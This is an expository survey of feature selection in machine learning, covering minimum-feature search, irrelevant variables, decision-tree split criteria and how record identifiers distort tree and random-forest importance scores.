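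Chen, Hong and Wang prove in *The Minimum Feature Subset Selection Problem* (1997) that finding the smallest subset is NP-hard. No known algorithm is therefore fast on every table, and one that was would also give fast solutions to many other hard problems. According to *Target Curricula via Selection of Minimum Feature Sets* (2017), Davies and Russell proved in 1994 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a table has a consistent set of k features, for a given k.

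A small k probably does not make the search manageable. *Separating Sets of Strings by Finding Matching Patterns is Almost Always Hard* (2016) lists the problem as W[2]-complete when k is the parameter. Complexity theorists take this as strong evidence against any algorithm whose running time grows steeply with k but only moderately with the size of the table. Beretta and colleagues point to a sharper result for the related task of testing whether any k features suffice. Under a standard conjecture about logical satisfiability, no algorithm that works for all data sources can reduce the exponent in the running time nᵏ by more than a negligible amount. When the features are independent coin tosses, a faster method runs in about n^(0.6k) time.

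The usual way around the difficulty is to translate the task into Set Cover, which has good approximate solvers. For every pair of one ill and one healthy patient, at least one chosen feature must differ between the two. The table of eight patients has 12 such pairs. Feature A separates eight of them, B eight and C six, while A and B together separate all 12. A greedy solver picks the feature that separates the most pairs, then repeatedly picks the one that separates the most remaining pairs until none are left.

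The record number separates all 12 pairs by itself, so a greedy solver picks it first and stops. Chen and colleagues propose a greedy algorithm, which they ran on handwritten numerals. Approximation makes the search faster, but it doesn't stop the solver from choosing an identifier, which is the easiest possible solution to the covering problem. The problem is hard only when the table has no identifier. Van Horn and Martinez show that even approximating the minimum number of inputs is difficult for single-layer networks.

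### When irrelevant features help

All of this assumes that the true rule uses few features. Helmbold and Long (2012), in *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables*, study the opposite case, in which many features each carry a little information. Their example has two equally common classes and 100,000 yes/no variables. Of these, 1,000 are relevant, and each agrees with the class either 60% or 40% of the time. The other 99,000 are coin tosses. The learner sees 100 training examples and keeps every variable, or its opposite, that agrees with the class on at least a chosen share of those examples. It then predicts by majority vote of the kept variables.

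Helmbold and Long ran this three times, with 1,000 test examples each time. The most accurate models were more than 90% accurate. They used more variables than there were training examples, and most of those variables were irrelevant. Models in which fewer than a quarter of the variables were irrelevant did far worse.

Suppose the learner keeps only variables that agree with the label on at least 70 of the 100 examples. About 25 relevant variables and eight irrelevant ones pass, and their vote is wrong about 19% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 64 admits about 240 relevant variables and 660 irrelevant ones, yet the error rate falls to about 5%. This happens because the irrelevant votes mostly cancel out, while the weak advantages of the relevant ones add up. Helmbold and Long prove that when n independent variables vote and k of them are relevant, with an advantage of γ over guessing,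 the error is at most exp(−2γ²k²/n). Because k is squared in this bound and n is not, an increase in k can outweigh a larger proportional increase in n.

They also prove a limit for selective learners. If at least a fraction λ of the variables in a learner's models are relevant on average, its error stays above about λ/4 as the number of relevant variables grows, their share of all variables shrinks, and each becomes weaker. The inclusive vote's error approaches zero under the same conditions. A learner whose variables are 80% relevant would therefore have an error rate of at least about 20%.

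FOCUS would do badly on their illustration for a simpler reason, which is that there is no small true rule to find, and the theorem gives no guarantee in that case. By the counting used for chance matches, dozens of sets of five irrelevant variables should separate the 100 training labels by luck, so FOCUS would very probably stop at five variables or fewer. Even if all five were relevant, the best rule using them would be wrong 32% of the time.

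The result assumes that the variables are independent, or nearly so, once the class is known. Helmbold and Long note that a large block of identical irrelevant variables would dominate the vote, and that the practical importance of the effect depends on how closely real data resemble their model. They extend their bound for voting to variables that each depend on a limited number of others, but the bound weakens as that number grows. They study a learner that gives each variable one vote, so their model does not cover a unique identifier with its own answer for every training patient.

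*On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables* concludes that accurate prediction does not validate the variables a model uses. With 100 examples and such weak relationships, nobody can say with confidence whether any particular variable is relevant, yet the vote can still be accurate. A researcher who treated the 900 variables in the better vote as causes would be wrong about more than 600 of them.

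## Experiments on searches for the smallest subset

If its assumptions hold, the sample-complexity theorem implies that irrelevant features only slightly increase the number of training examples FOCUS needs. Almuallim and Dietterich compared FOCUS with two decision-tree programs, ID3 and FRINGE, on randomly chosen rules over yes/no features. FRINGE, written by Pagallo and Haussler, also builds new features by combining old ones. According to Langley and Sage's summary, adding irrelevant features hardly affected FOCUS for a given number of training examples, while ID3 and FRINGE became significantly less accurate.

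FOCUS passes its chosen features to ID3, so the difference in results between FOCUS and plain ID3 comes from the search for a subset. ID3 picks one feature at a time, and on rules like Correlated XOR, where no feature helps by itself, its first choice depends on chance.

The conditions suited FOCUS, since some small set of yes/no features always fitted the labels exactly. The experiments also compare a search for small sets with greedy programs that do not search for them. They don't settle whether the smallest hypothesis that fits the data is the best one to pick.

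### Every tree that fits

Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, tested this by building every decision tree consistent with the training data. Their main experiment has five yes/no features, A, B, X, Y and Z. An example is positive if X, Y and Z are all present or if A and B are both present, so 11 of the 32 possible examples are positive. In each of 100 trials, they drew 20 examples at random for training and kept the other 12 for testing. They then used a massively parallel computer to build every tree that classified all 20 training examples correctly, leaving out trees with pointless tests. They measured tree size by the number of tests.

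The smallest tree that expresses the true rule has eight tests, but many wrong trees also fit 20 examples. When any trees with eight tests fitted the training data, there were 377 of them on average, and about 18 of those made no errors on the test examples. With 13 tests, about 5,000 trees fitted the training data, and 67 of them were correct.

The smallest trees were not the most accurate on average. Trees with five tests were more accurate than trees with four, and trees with seven were more accurate than trees with six. The average error rose steadily from seven tests to 16, then fell again among the largest trees.

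Murphy and Pazzani looked for flaws in the design that might explain this. They discarded training sets with an unusual mix of labels or feature values, which left 69 of the 100, and trees with four tests still did worse than trees with five. They made sure the training set included two examples, where possible, for each leaf of a correct tree, and trees with six tests still did worse than trees with seven. They also drew training and test examples from the same 32 with repeats allowed, as the theory assumes. The error rates were lower because some test examples had also been in the training set, but the pattern was the same.

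They then trained on 31 of the 32 examples and tested on the one left over. A tree with fewer than eight tests cannot be right on all 32, so if it fits the 31 it must get the last one wrong. Such trees therefore had an error rate of 100% on unseen examples, although each was wrong on only one of the 32 possible examples, or about 3%.

Whether the smallest trees are the most accurate depends on the true rule. When the label was A, or A and B together, they were. In a table of space shuttle landings, error also rose steadily with tree size. In a small table about fitting contact lenses, the smallest consistent trees were not always the best.

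### Why the smaller tree still wins more often

Murphy and Pazzani ran another 1,000 trials with the first rule and compared consistent trees in pairs. In a random pair, the smaller tree was more often the more accurate one, and its advantage generally grew with the difference in size. This is compatible with the earlier result because most of the pairs come from a different part of the size range. There are a handful of consistent trees with four tests and thousands with 12 or 13, so a random pair nearly always consists of two fairly large trees, and error rises with size in that range.

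The smallest tree for each training set also beat larger trees more often than it lost to them at nearly every difference in size. The exceptions came from the rare trials that produced both an extremely small tree and an extremely large one. Average error can still be lower for slightly larger trees, because the averages mix training sets. Suppose one training set allows a tree with four tests and 40% error, and its trees with five tests have 45% error. Another allows no tree with four tests, and its trees with five have 20% error. The smallest tree is best in both cases, yet the average error is 40% for four tests and 32.5% for five. In the experiment, training sets that allowed very small trees did tend to produce worse trees of every size, probably because they lacked the examples that would have ruled the small trees out.

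The mixing is not the whole explanation, because the best choice also depended on the size of the smallest tree:

| Tests in the smallest consistent tree | Training sets out of 1,000 | Size most likely to be most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | 5 |
| 4 | 300 | 5 |
| 5 | 351 | 5 |
| 6 | 211 | 8 |
| 7 | 71 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 |

In 599 of the 1,000 training sets, the best choice was a tree larger than the smallest one. When the smallest had six tests, a random consistent tree with eight tests was more accurate 56% of the time and equally accurate another 21%. But when the smallest had five tests, it was a better choice than a tree of any larger size, even though no tree with five tests can express the true rule.

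Nobody could use this table on a new problem, because it was worked out for one known rule. Murphy and Pazzani suggest that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, may be "a philosophical statement about the distribution of concepts" that a learner is likely to encounter. They still recommend simpler hypotheses when a learner has no prior knowledge of the problem. They see no substitute for prior knowledge when the rule is complicated, because too many complicated hypotheses fit any small sample.

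### Few tests and few features

A tree's size is not the number of features it uses, so these results bear only indirectly on the MIN-FEATURES bias. In Murphy and Pazzani's main experiment, FOCUS could drop a feature only if no two training examples with different labels differed in that feature alone. Counting the possible training sets of 20 examples shows that FOCUS would keep all five features for slightly more than half of them. In those cases the MIN-FEATURES bias does not narrow down the thousands of consistent trees, but a preference for small trees still does.

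The two preferences can also conflict. A tree for the rule "an odd number of these five features are present" uses only five features but needs 31 tests, the most that five yes/no features allow. In *Feature Selection and Classification*, Liu and Setiono tested their program on such a rule, with five irrelevant features added to the data. The program tries random subsets and keeps the one with the lowest estimated error, preferring the smaller subset in a tie. It found the five relevant features, and C4.5 then built a larger and much more accurate tree from them than it had from all ten. The same happened with Monk1, the robot task.

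John and colleagues designed another table, CorrAL, which shows an advantage of requiring consistency. Its label is positive when A0 and A1 are both present or B0 and B1 are both present. A fifth feature is irrelevant, and a sixth agrees with the label 75% of the time. ID3 and C4.5 both put the sixth feature at the top of the tree because it is the best single predictor, and this makes the tree less accurate. A search for a consistent subset does not favour a feature for being right 75% of the time, so the sixth feature is unnecessary once A0, A1, B0 and B1 separate the labels.

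### Pruning backwards

Langley and Sage wanted to handle combinations of features as FOCUS does, but with less computation. Almuallim and Dietterich had acknowledged that FOCUS's search was impractical for rules with many features, and a similar method by Schlimmer had to limit the length of the combinations it considered. Langley and Sage's program, OBLIVION, starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose removal least reduces estimated accuracy. It stops when any further removal would increase the number of errors. Working backwards helps because removing a relevant feature makes predictions worse even if that feature is useless by itself, so a greedy search is often enough.

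One experiment tested OBLIVION on a rule that is true when features A, B and C are all present or all absent, with up to nine irrelevant features added. It measured how many training examples each program needed to reach 95% accuracy. For the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar training example, this number grew exponentially with the number of irrelevant features. For OBLIVION, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. C4.5 did as well as OBLIVION on simple "and" rules, but the number of examples it needed appeared to grow exponentially on rules like this one.

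This advantage did not appear on real data. On voting records, mushrooms, DNA sequences and breast cancer, all three methods learned equally fast. C4.5 learned fastest on chess endgames and tied with OBLIVION on a language task. Langley and Sage concluded that few existing datasets contained many irrelevant features, and that the unused features in the first four were probably redundant.

*Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) reports a consistent result. On most of the tables Holte studied, the best rule based on a single feature was about as accurate as the rules that most learning programs produced, so small subsets can predict well on such data. But these rules did not have to fit the training labels perfectly. FOCUS does require a perfect fit, which distinguishes it from a general preference for simplicity.

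In *Useful Feature Subsets and Rough Set Reducts*, Kohavi and Frasca predicted labels by looking up cases in a table and chose which features to include as columns. The most useful features were not necessarily a minimal set that preserved all the distinctions between labels. In practical situations, leaving out some of the features that belong to every such set could improve accuracy. FOCUS always keeps those features because the training labels can't be separated without them.

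### Allowing some inconsistency

The obvious way to relax the requirement is to let a subset get some training examples wrong. The inconsistency rate is the fraction of training examples whose label differs from the most common label among examples with the same values for all the chosen features. FOCUS requires a rate of zero. Liu and Setiono (1996), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Feature Selection*, use a filter that searches random subsets for a small one whose rate is below a threshold. They report that it is fast and that an independent user applied it to huge datasets.

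Suppose the made-up hospital table records the three findings for 1,000 patients, a quarter of whom have both A and B, and a doctor has misdiagnosed ten of them. No set of findings is likely to be consistent, but A and B together have an inconsistency rate of only 1%, compared with about 25% for A alone. With a threshold of 1%, the search still recovers the true rule's features.

The threshold is much harder to set for a small table. If the doctor wrongly records patient 38 as healthy in the table of eight, the rate for A with B is one in eight. Only one patient is then recorded as ill, so the rate for the empty set is also one in eight. Any threshold that accepts A with B therefore also accepts the empty set.

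Allowing exceptions also makes chance matches more common. With 20 patients, ten of them ill, a column of coin tosses is 21 times as likely to pass if one exception is allowed, because it can either match every patient or miss any one of the 20.

The relaxation does not stop the search from selecting a record number stored in one column, because that column's inconsistency rate is zero, which is below every threshold, and no non-empty subset is smaller. It does fix the case where label errors make the true findings inconsistent and push FOCUS towards the individual bits of an identifier.

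### Twenty examples and thousands of columns

Kuncheva, Matthews and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Selection from High-Dimensional Data with Very Low Sample Size*, give an example very close to a FOCUS search. They trained on 20 sonar readings, ten from each of two classes, and kept 188 for testing. After ranking the 60 features, they tried all 1,023 non-empty subsets of the top ten with a linear classifier. Several subsets gave no training errors, and from these they picked one with the fewest features.

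That subset had three features and misclassified 75 of the 188 test examples (39.9%). Using all ten features gave 72 mistakes (38.3%), and the best of the 1,023 subsets, which had six features, gave 52 (27.7%). The difference between 75 and 72 is too small to matter, but the gap to 52 is large, and nothing in the training data indicated which subset would achieve it. The search covered every subset, so a better search could not have helped.

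Kuncheva and colleagues also calculate how many examples it takes to tell a good feature from a slightly worse one. If one feature gives 85% accuracy and another 80%, and their errors are independent, it takes about 446. This figure is optimistic because it is the sample size at which the expected test result just reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss the difference about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 900 examples.

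They then repeated the experiment on 20 datasets with between 256 and 22,283 features, again using ten examples per class. They combined seven classifiers with five ways of ranking features and several ways of choosing a subset, including a search for the best three of the top 20. The two best combinations were both linear classifiers that used every feature. For nearest neighbour and some other classifiers, keeping the top 20 features worked better than keeping them all. Searching for the best three rarely helped with any classifier. Kuncheva and colleagues advise against selecting features at all when a dataset has so many features and so few examples, at least if the goal is accuracy.

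This fits Helmbold and Long's argument that a vote among many weak features can be more accurate than a few carefully chosen ones. It does not refute the sample-complexity theorem, whose guarantee for tables with thousands of columns requires far more than 20 examples.

### Best subsets in regression

Statisticians have for decades studied best subset selection, a method closely related to FOCUS. It is used in linear regression, where the label is a number and the model predicts it with a weighted sum of the features. Best subset selection finds the k features that give the smallest squared error on the training data. When the labels have no noise, one can instead look for the fewest features that fit them exactly, which is the MIN-FEATURES bias applied to linear rules.

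The search was long considered impossible with more than about 30 features. In 2016 Bertsimas, King and Mazumder used modern optimisation software to solve it for hundreds or even thousands of features. In their simulations, best subset selection predicted better than competing methods, including the lasso, which limits the sum of the absolute weights. The lasso drops some features and shrinks the weights of the rest towards zero.

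In *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017) repeated the simulations with more noise. Best subset selection generally did better when the signal-to-noise ratio (the variance of the true predictions divided by the variance of the noise) was high, and the lasso did better when it was low. A version of the lasso that partly undoes the shrinkage did best overall. Forward stepwise selection, which greedily adds one feature at a time, performed much like best subset selection throughout, so finding the true optimum gained little over a faster approximation.

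Which result matters in practice depends on how noisy real data are. At a signal-to-noise ratio of r, a perfect model explains r/(1 + r) of the variance. Bertsimas and colleagues used ratios from about 2 to 10, at which a perfect model explains 67% to 91%. Hastie and colleagues consider 50% rare for noisy observational data and 20% more typical, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.25.

They trace the weakness at low ratios to the flexibility of the search. A model's degrees of freedom measure how closely it follows its particular training labels. A model with three features fixed in advance has three degrees of freedom, but a model with the best three of 30 has more, because the choice of features also depends on the labels. In the lasso, shrinkage offsets this increase, and the degrees of freedom equal the average number of features selected. The number of features in a model is therefore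 a poor guide to how much it can overfit, unless one also knows how many were available.

Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression*, give a theory for the same pattern. In older analyses, best subset selection was close to optimal in the worst case, but the worst case always had a strong signal. Ghosh and colleagues limit the signal's strength and assume that the features are independent and normally distributed and that only a small fraction are relevant. At low and moderate signal strengths, the ratio of best subset selection's worst-case error to the lowest achievable one then increases without limit as the problem grows. When the signal is weakest, the best method is ridge regression, which shrinks every weight but drops no features.

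A rough calculation shows why. Suppose ten of 1,000 features are relevant, and each has a true weight equal to the typical error in estimating it. Among the 990 irrelevant features, the ten largest estimates will be nearly three times that error by chance, so they are selected instead of almost all the relevant ones. The total squared error in the weights is then about nine times what it would be if all the weights were set to zero.

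*Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) treats it as settled that best subset selection tends to pick spurious predictors when the signal is weak, and cites earlier work for this. The noise-free case, which Almuallim and Dietterich assumed, remains the favourable one.

### A table with an identifier in it

These experiments are evidence about chance matches and noise, but almost none could have exposed the problem with the social security number, because their tables contain no such column. Murphy and Pazzani's main experiment has only yes/no features, and every combination of them is a possible example. In the regression studies, even if a record number were added, it could fit only by chance, because a linear model, like a single-layer network, cannot use one column to store an answer for each patient. If an analyst gave each patient's number its own yes/no column,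 a preference for few columns would count against using them.

Wang and Sundaresh, in *Selecting Features by Vertical Compactness of Data*, are an exception. They point out that an analyst can delete a social security number by hand, but that other harmful columns are less obvious. They therefore count rows instead of columns. Among the subsets with an acceptable inconsistency rate, they choose the one that leaves the fewest distinct rows when all other columns are deleted. In the table of eight patients, the record number leaves eight distinct rows and A with B leaves four, so A with B is preferred. However, the first bit of the number, which is a chance match, leaves only two, so the criterion would select it over both.

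They tried the method on several standard tables. One of them, Monk2, includes an ID column, and the method selected every feature except the ID. This success is weaker than it appears, because the ID and the other features tie on the stated criterion. The rule in Monk2 depends on all six attributes of the robots, and no two training robots have the same six values, so the attributes leave as many distinct rows as the ID does. The search probably kept the attributes because it reached them first, and it might have kept the ID if that had been the first column.

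The criterion works better on Monk1. The three relevant attributes allow only 36 combinations, far fewer than the 124 training robots, so the criterion would select them over an ID column in any position. Tables of measurements are harder. In Abalone (shellfish) and Pima (diabetes), the method kept three of eight features but barely reduced the number of distinct rows. Wang and Sundaresh attribute this to continuous features, whose values seldom repeat.

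## Identifiers in decision trees and random forests

FOCUS selects a record number because it minimises the number of columns it uses. The decision-tree program ID3 instead picks the feature that most reduces uncertainty about the label at each step, but it also picks a unique identifier if the table contains one.

### Information gain on 14 days

In *Data Mining*, Witten, Frank and Hall work through an example with 14 days of weather data. The label is whether people played outdoors, which they did on nine of the days.

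ID3 measures uncertainty by entropy. If a fraction p of the rows in a group have the label "yes", the group's entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when all the rows have the same label and 1 when the labels are evenly divided. For the 14 days it is 0.940. The information gain of a feature is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the groups after the split, weighted by group size.

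Outlook has three values. People played on two of the five sunny days and three of the five rainy days, so each of those groups has an entropy of 0.971. They played on all four overcast days, so that group has an entropy of 0. The weighted average is about 0.69, which makes the gain 0.247 bits.

Suppose the table also has an ID code, with a different letter for each day. Splitting on it gives 14 groups of one day each, all with zero entropy. The gain is the full 0.940 bits, almost four times that of Outlook. ID3 puts the code at the root of the tree and stops, because each group contains only one class. The result is a one-level tree like the one FOCUS produces from a record number, and it has no branch for a fifteenth day.

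Quinlan, who developed ID3, discusses the problem in *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986). A milder form had appeared in a medical task, where the gain criterion chose the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, although specialists thought other features were more relevant. Quinlan notes that dividing one value of a feature into two never lowers the feature's gain. Hall's example of the randomly split feature is a case of this rule. In the extreme case, a random feature whose values never repeat has the highest possible gain.

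### The gain ratio

Quinlan's correction divides the gain by the split information, which is the entropy of the split itself, ignoring the labels. If the groups contain fractions q₁, q₂, … of the rows, then

split information = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

gain ratio = gain / split information.

For the ID code, the split information is log₂ 14, or 3.807 bits.

| Feature | Groups | Gain | Split information | Gain ratio |
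|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID code | 14 | 0.940 | 3.807 | 0.247 |
| Outlook | 3 | 0.247 | 1.577 | 0.157 |
| Humidity | 2 | 0.152 | 1.000 | 0.152 |
| Windy | 2 | 0.048 | 0.985 | 0.049 |
| Temperature | 3 | 0.029 | 1.557 | 0.019 |

The code's lead over Outlook shrinks from a factor of 3.8 to a factor of 1.6, but it still comes first.

More rows help, because the code's split information keeps growing while its gain cannot exceed the entropy of the labels. With 70 days in the same proportions, its gain ratio would be 0.153, just below that of Outlook. The number of rows needed depends heavily on how good the best real feature is. Suppose half the patients in a table are ill, and half have a certain finding. An identifier for n patients then has a gain ratio of 1/log₂ n, and the finding overtakes it at these table sizes:

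| How often the finding agrees with the label | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 40 |
| 70% | 344 |
| 65% | about 37,000 |
| 60% | about 23 billion |

So the gain ratio offers protection against an identifier when some feature is a strong predictor by itself, but practically none when the label depends on many weak features, or on a combination such as Correlated XOR, where no single feature has any gain.

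The gain ratio can also be high for a feature with a tiny gain, because a very uneven split has little split information. Quinlan therefore compares ratios only among features with at least average gain. In the original weather table the average is 0.119, and Outlook and Humidity qualify. Adding the ID code raises the average to 0.283, which is more than Outlook's gain, so the rule, applied literally, leaves the code as the only candidate. More days in the same proportions would not change this, because all the gains would stay the same. One more column with zero gain would lower the average to 0.236, and Outlook would qualify again.

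### Other safeguards in single trees

According to Witten and colleagues, the standard fix is an ad hoc test that stops the program from splitting on columns like the ID code. Others have tried to change the splits or how the program scores them.

ASSISTANT, a program by Kononenko and colleagues, allows only two branches per test, one for a chosen set of values and one for the rest. Quinlan argues that with binary tests "there can be no bias" in favour of features with many values. This seems wrong for identifiers. The program could send the codes of the nine days with play down one branch and the other five codes down the other. The gain and split information of that split are both 0.940, so its gain ratio is 1, the highest possible. Quinlan notes that a feature with v values allows 2^(v−1) − 1 such splits, or 524,287 for 20 values, but treats this as a problem of computing time. It is also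 a source of bias, since every extra split is another chance to match the labels by luck.

Hart proposed a method that works better in principle, which is to pick the feature with the strongest evidence of a connection to the label in a chi-square test. For a unique identifier, the chi-square statistic always equals the number of rows, whatever the labels are. With 14 days the statistic is 14, and the expected value with no connection is about 13, so the p-value is about 0.37. Outlook has a p-value of 0.17 and Humidity one of 0.09, so Humidity would go at the root. These p-values are rough, because the test requires expected counts above four and those for the ID code are below one. Still, under this test the identifier's perfect fit correctly counts as no evidence of a connection.

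C4.5 tests a numeric identifier against a threshold, such as "above 31". Quinlan (1996), in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5*, notes that a column with N distinct values has N − 1 possible thresholds, which gives it an advantage over columns with fewer values. Release 8 of C4.5 compensates by subtracting a penalty based on description length, log₂(N − 1)/n, from the gain, where n is the number of rows. For 14 days with 14 different numbers, the penalty is 0.264 bits.

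To test the change, Quinlan added 20 random columns to each of 20 datasets. Ten of the columns held random decimals, which almost never repeat and so resemble record numbers, and the other ten had ten values each. The extra columns raised the previous release's error rate by 12% on average and had a much smaller effect on Release 8. On the enlarged datasets, Release 8 had a 10% lower error rate than the previous release, and its trees were about a third smaller. For one heart disease dataset, the error rate fell from 30.3% to 22.6%. The penalty does not apply to an identifier stored as a category, because a test on a category has no threshold.

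Another option is to require a minimum number of rows in each group. Holte's single-feature rules need this because, as Witten and colleagues point out, a rule based on a time stamp could otherwise avoid all errors by cutting time into as many intervals as needed. Holte chose a minimum of six examples of the majority label per interval. An ID code with one row per value can't meet a minimum above one, but splitting a numeric identifier at a threshold can produce groups that do.

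It is less clear whether the choice of scoring formula matters on ordinary tables. *An Empirical Comparison of Selection Measures for Decision-Tree Induction* (Mingers, 1989) compared several formulas in four domains and found that the choice affected the size of the trees but not their accuracy, even when the program picked features at random. A tree can often recover from a poor split by testing better features further down, but not from a split with one branch per row, because each branch then has only one row and cannot be split again.

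### Importance scores in random forests

A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees by vote. The program grows each tree on a random sample of the rows, usually drawn with replacement, and considers only a random subset of the features at each split. The trees normally grow until their leaves are pure. Individual trees overfit, but their errors partly cancel in the vote.

Analysts also use random forests to select features, by ranking the features on an importance score. The default score in most software is impurity importance, also called Gini importance. Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p) for a group in which a fraction p has the label "yes", so, like entropy, it is zero for a pure group. The importance of a feature is the total reduction in impurity from all the splits that use it, averaged over the trees.

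Impurity importance favours features with many values because they can be split in more ways. If the program considers every way to divide the categories in two, a feature with two categories has one possible split, a feature with four has seven, and a feature with ten has 511. The best of 511 useless splits will usually look better than a single useless split. The score is also calculated from the training rows, so splits deep in a tree that separate a handful of rows by luck count as real improvements.

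*Unbiased variable importance for random forests* (Loecher, 2020) gives an example of this with an identifier. Loecher trained a forest to predict which Titanic passengers survived, using passenger ID along with age, sex and ticket class. The ID ranked third in impurity importance. It still ranked third after Loecher shuffled the IDs, so the order in which passengers were numbered did not explain its rank.

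Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, varied the number of values per feature in simulated tables. Each table had 120 rows, one continuous feature and four features with two, four, ten and 20 categories. When none of the features was related to the label, impurity importance was strongly biased towards the continuous feature and those with many categories. They then made the label depend on the two-category feature alone, with "yes" in 30% of cases for one category and 70% for the other. Across 1,000 runs, impurity importance did not identify the relevant feature. When Loecher repeated this experiment with a slightly weaker effect, that feature had the lowest average score of the five.

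Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021), in *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, studied single trees and boosted trees. Boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and XGBoost is a widely used program for it. They generated labels with random trees that used three of seven features. They kept all seven features continuous in one version and rounded four of them to 2, 4, 10 and 20 values in another. They then measured how much importance each method assigned to the four unused features.

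With the rounding, the importance that CART, a standard program for single trees, gave to the unused features fell more slowly as the sample grew. XGBoost gave them more importance than CART did, but the rounding made little difference to it, so cardinality does not explain its poorer result. Optimal Trees, which searches for the best tree as a whole, did best and was unaffected by the rounding. Dunn and colleagues work for the company that makes Optimal Trees, so an independent replication would be useful.

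Dunn and colleagues also tested SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features and is popular for explaining boosted trees. In a simpler regression task with 5,000 training examples, three continuous features were unrelated to the label. SHAP assigned these features 20% of the total importance when noise was low and 32% when it was high. CART assigned them about 0.1% or less in both cases, because the researchers had pruned its trees using held-out data. SHAP's figures may still accurately describe the XGBoost model, if that model had overfitted to the three features, but they are a poor guide to which features matter in the world.

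### Removing the bias

Permutation importance measures how much shuffling one column worsens the predictions. If the rows were not used to build the trees, a unique identifier should score close to zero, because its values in those rows were already arbitrary. In Loecher's example, the passenger ID no longer stood out.

scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, a tutorial from a widely used software library, makes the same comparison with two random columns. One has a different value for every Titanic passenger, and the other has three values. The forest classified every training passenger correctly and 81.4% of the test passengers. Impurity importance ranked the all-different column among the most important features. Permutation importance on the test passengers put both random columns close to zero, but on the training passengers it ranked them significantly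 higher. Shuffling is therefore not enough by itself, and the rows have to be new to the model.

The tutorial then requires at least 20 passengers in each leaf. Training accuracy falls to 81.0%, test accuracy rises to 83.2%, and the random columns lose importance on both the training and test sets. The new model classifies only about six more test passengers correctly, so the gain could be luck.

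Strobl and colleagues found that the permutation importance scores of irrelevant features averaged close to zero, but varied more from run to run for features with more categories. In a single analysis, an irrelevant feature with 20 categories could therefore outrank the relevant one by chance.

Their remedy is a forest of conditional-inference trees. At each step, the program tests every feature for independence from the label, picks the one with the lowest p-value, and only then looks for the best place to split it. This is close to Hart's proposal. An exact version of the test would give an identifier stored as categories a p-value of 1, because the identifier fits every reshuffling of the labels equally well.

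Strobl and colleagues also had to draw each tree's rows without repeats, because repeated rows exaggerate chance differences between categories, more so for features with more categories. The table compares their version with the standard forest, which draws rows with repeats. "Found" means that the relevant feature had the highest permutation importance, which would happen 20% of the time by guessing. The last column is the error rate of the best possible rule.

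| "Yes" in the two categories | Found, standard | Found, conditional | Error, standard | Error, conditional | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% | 49.5% | 48.8% | 45% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% | 48.2% | 45.8% | 40% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% | 45.1% | 40.2% | 35% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% | 40.3% | 33.8% | 30% |

Most of the improvement in finding the feature comes from the type of tree rather than the sampling method. In the second row, conditional-inference trees grown on samples drawn with replacement already found it 65% of the time.

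The error rates qualify Loecher's view that overfitting in random forests affects the importance scores but not the predictions. In the last row, the standard forest's error rate is about ten percentage points higher than necessary, and the conditional forest's is about four points higher. However, this is a hard case, with one relevant feature and four useless ones that all offer more places to split than the relevant one. On real data on RNA editing in plants, the two forests' error rates differed by only about one percentage point.

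Permutation importance is slow to compute when there are many columns. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) corrects the impurity score instead. While the forest grows, its trees can split on either a feature or a shuffled copy of it, and the feature's corrected importance is its own score minus the copy's. A shuffled list of passenger IDs is another arbitrary list of IDs, so for an identifier the two scores should cancel on average.

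Nembrini and colleagues tested the correction on ten features that were unrelated to the outcome and had between 2 and 30 categories. The ordinary impurity score rose with the number of categories, while the corrected score was symmetric around zero for all ten, although it varied slightly more for features with many categories. On genetic data with 380,157 columns, the corrected score took about nine minutes to compute, compared with about six hours for permutation importance. Splits on shuffled copies are useless for prediction, so they recommend growing a separate forest to make predictions.

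Correlation between features causes a different bias, which these corrections were not designed to remove. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) found that permutation importance favours features that are correlated with others, because shuffling a whole column breaks its link with the other features as well as with the label. They propose a conditional shuffling scheme to correct this. The same bias could favour an identifier assigned in order of admission if patients' ages or treatments changed over time.

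### Identifiers in current tabular tools

Recent benchmarks include many tables with high-cardinality columns. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models, including boosted trees and tabular foundation models, on 142 datasets. The foundation models did worse than tuned traditional models on datasets with at least one categorical column of more than 50 values, but high cardinality had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for dataset size. Of these high-cardinality datasets, 43% had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others, and foundation models do badly on large tables in general.

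Grouped data remained difficult even after that control. In a grouped dataset, several rows belong to one hospital, customer or country, and the model has to predict for unseen groups. The column that names the group is an identifier whose values repeat in the training data but never appear in the test data. The benchmark deletes this column when each row has its own label, to prevent models from overfitting to it. When all the rows in a group share a label, the benchmark replaces the column with 50 numbers that encode the group.

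When the researchers kept the index column in datasets of the first kind, the ranking of the models changed considerably. Its correlation with the original ranking was 0.43, where 1 means no change. Deleting the column gave better results on average, but TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially when they switched off their special treatment of group columns. Deleting every such column is therefore not best for every learner, and *Beyond IID* recommends choosing the treatment during tuning.

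Human curators examined each dataset and recorded in its metadata which column identified the group, so the software did not have to discover it. The curators had tried partly automating the curation as a whole, with limited success. An analyst who loads an unfamiliar table has no such metadata.

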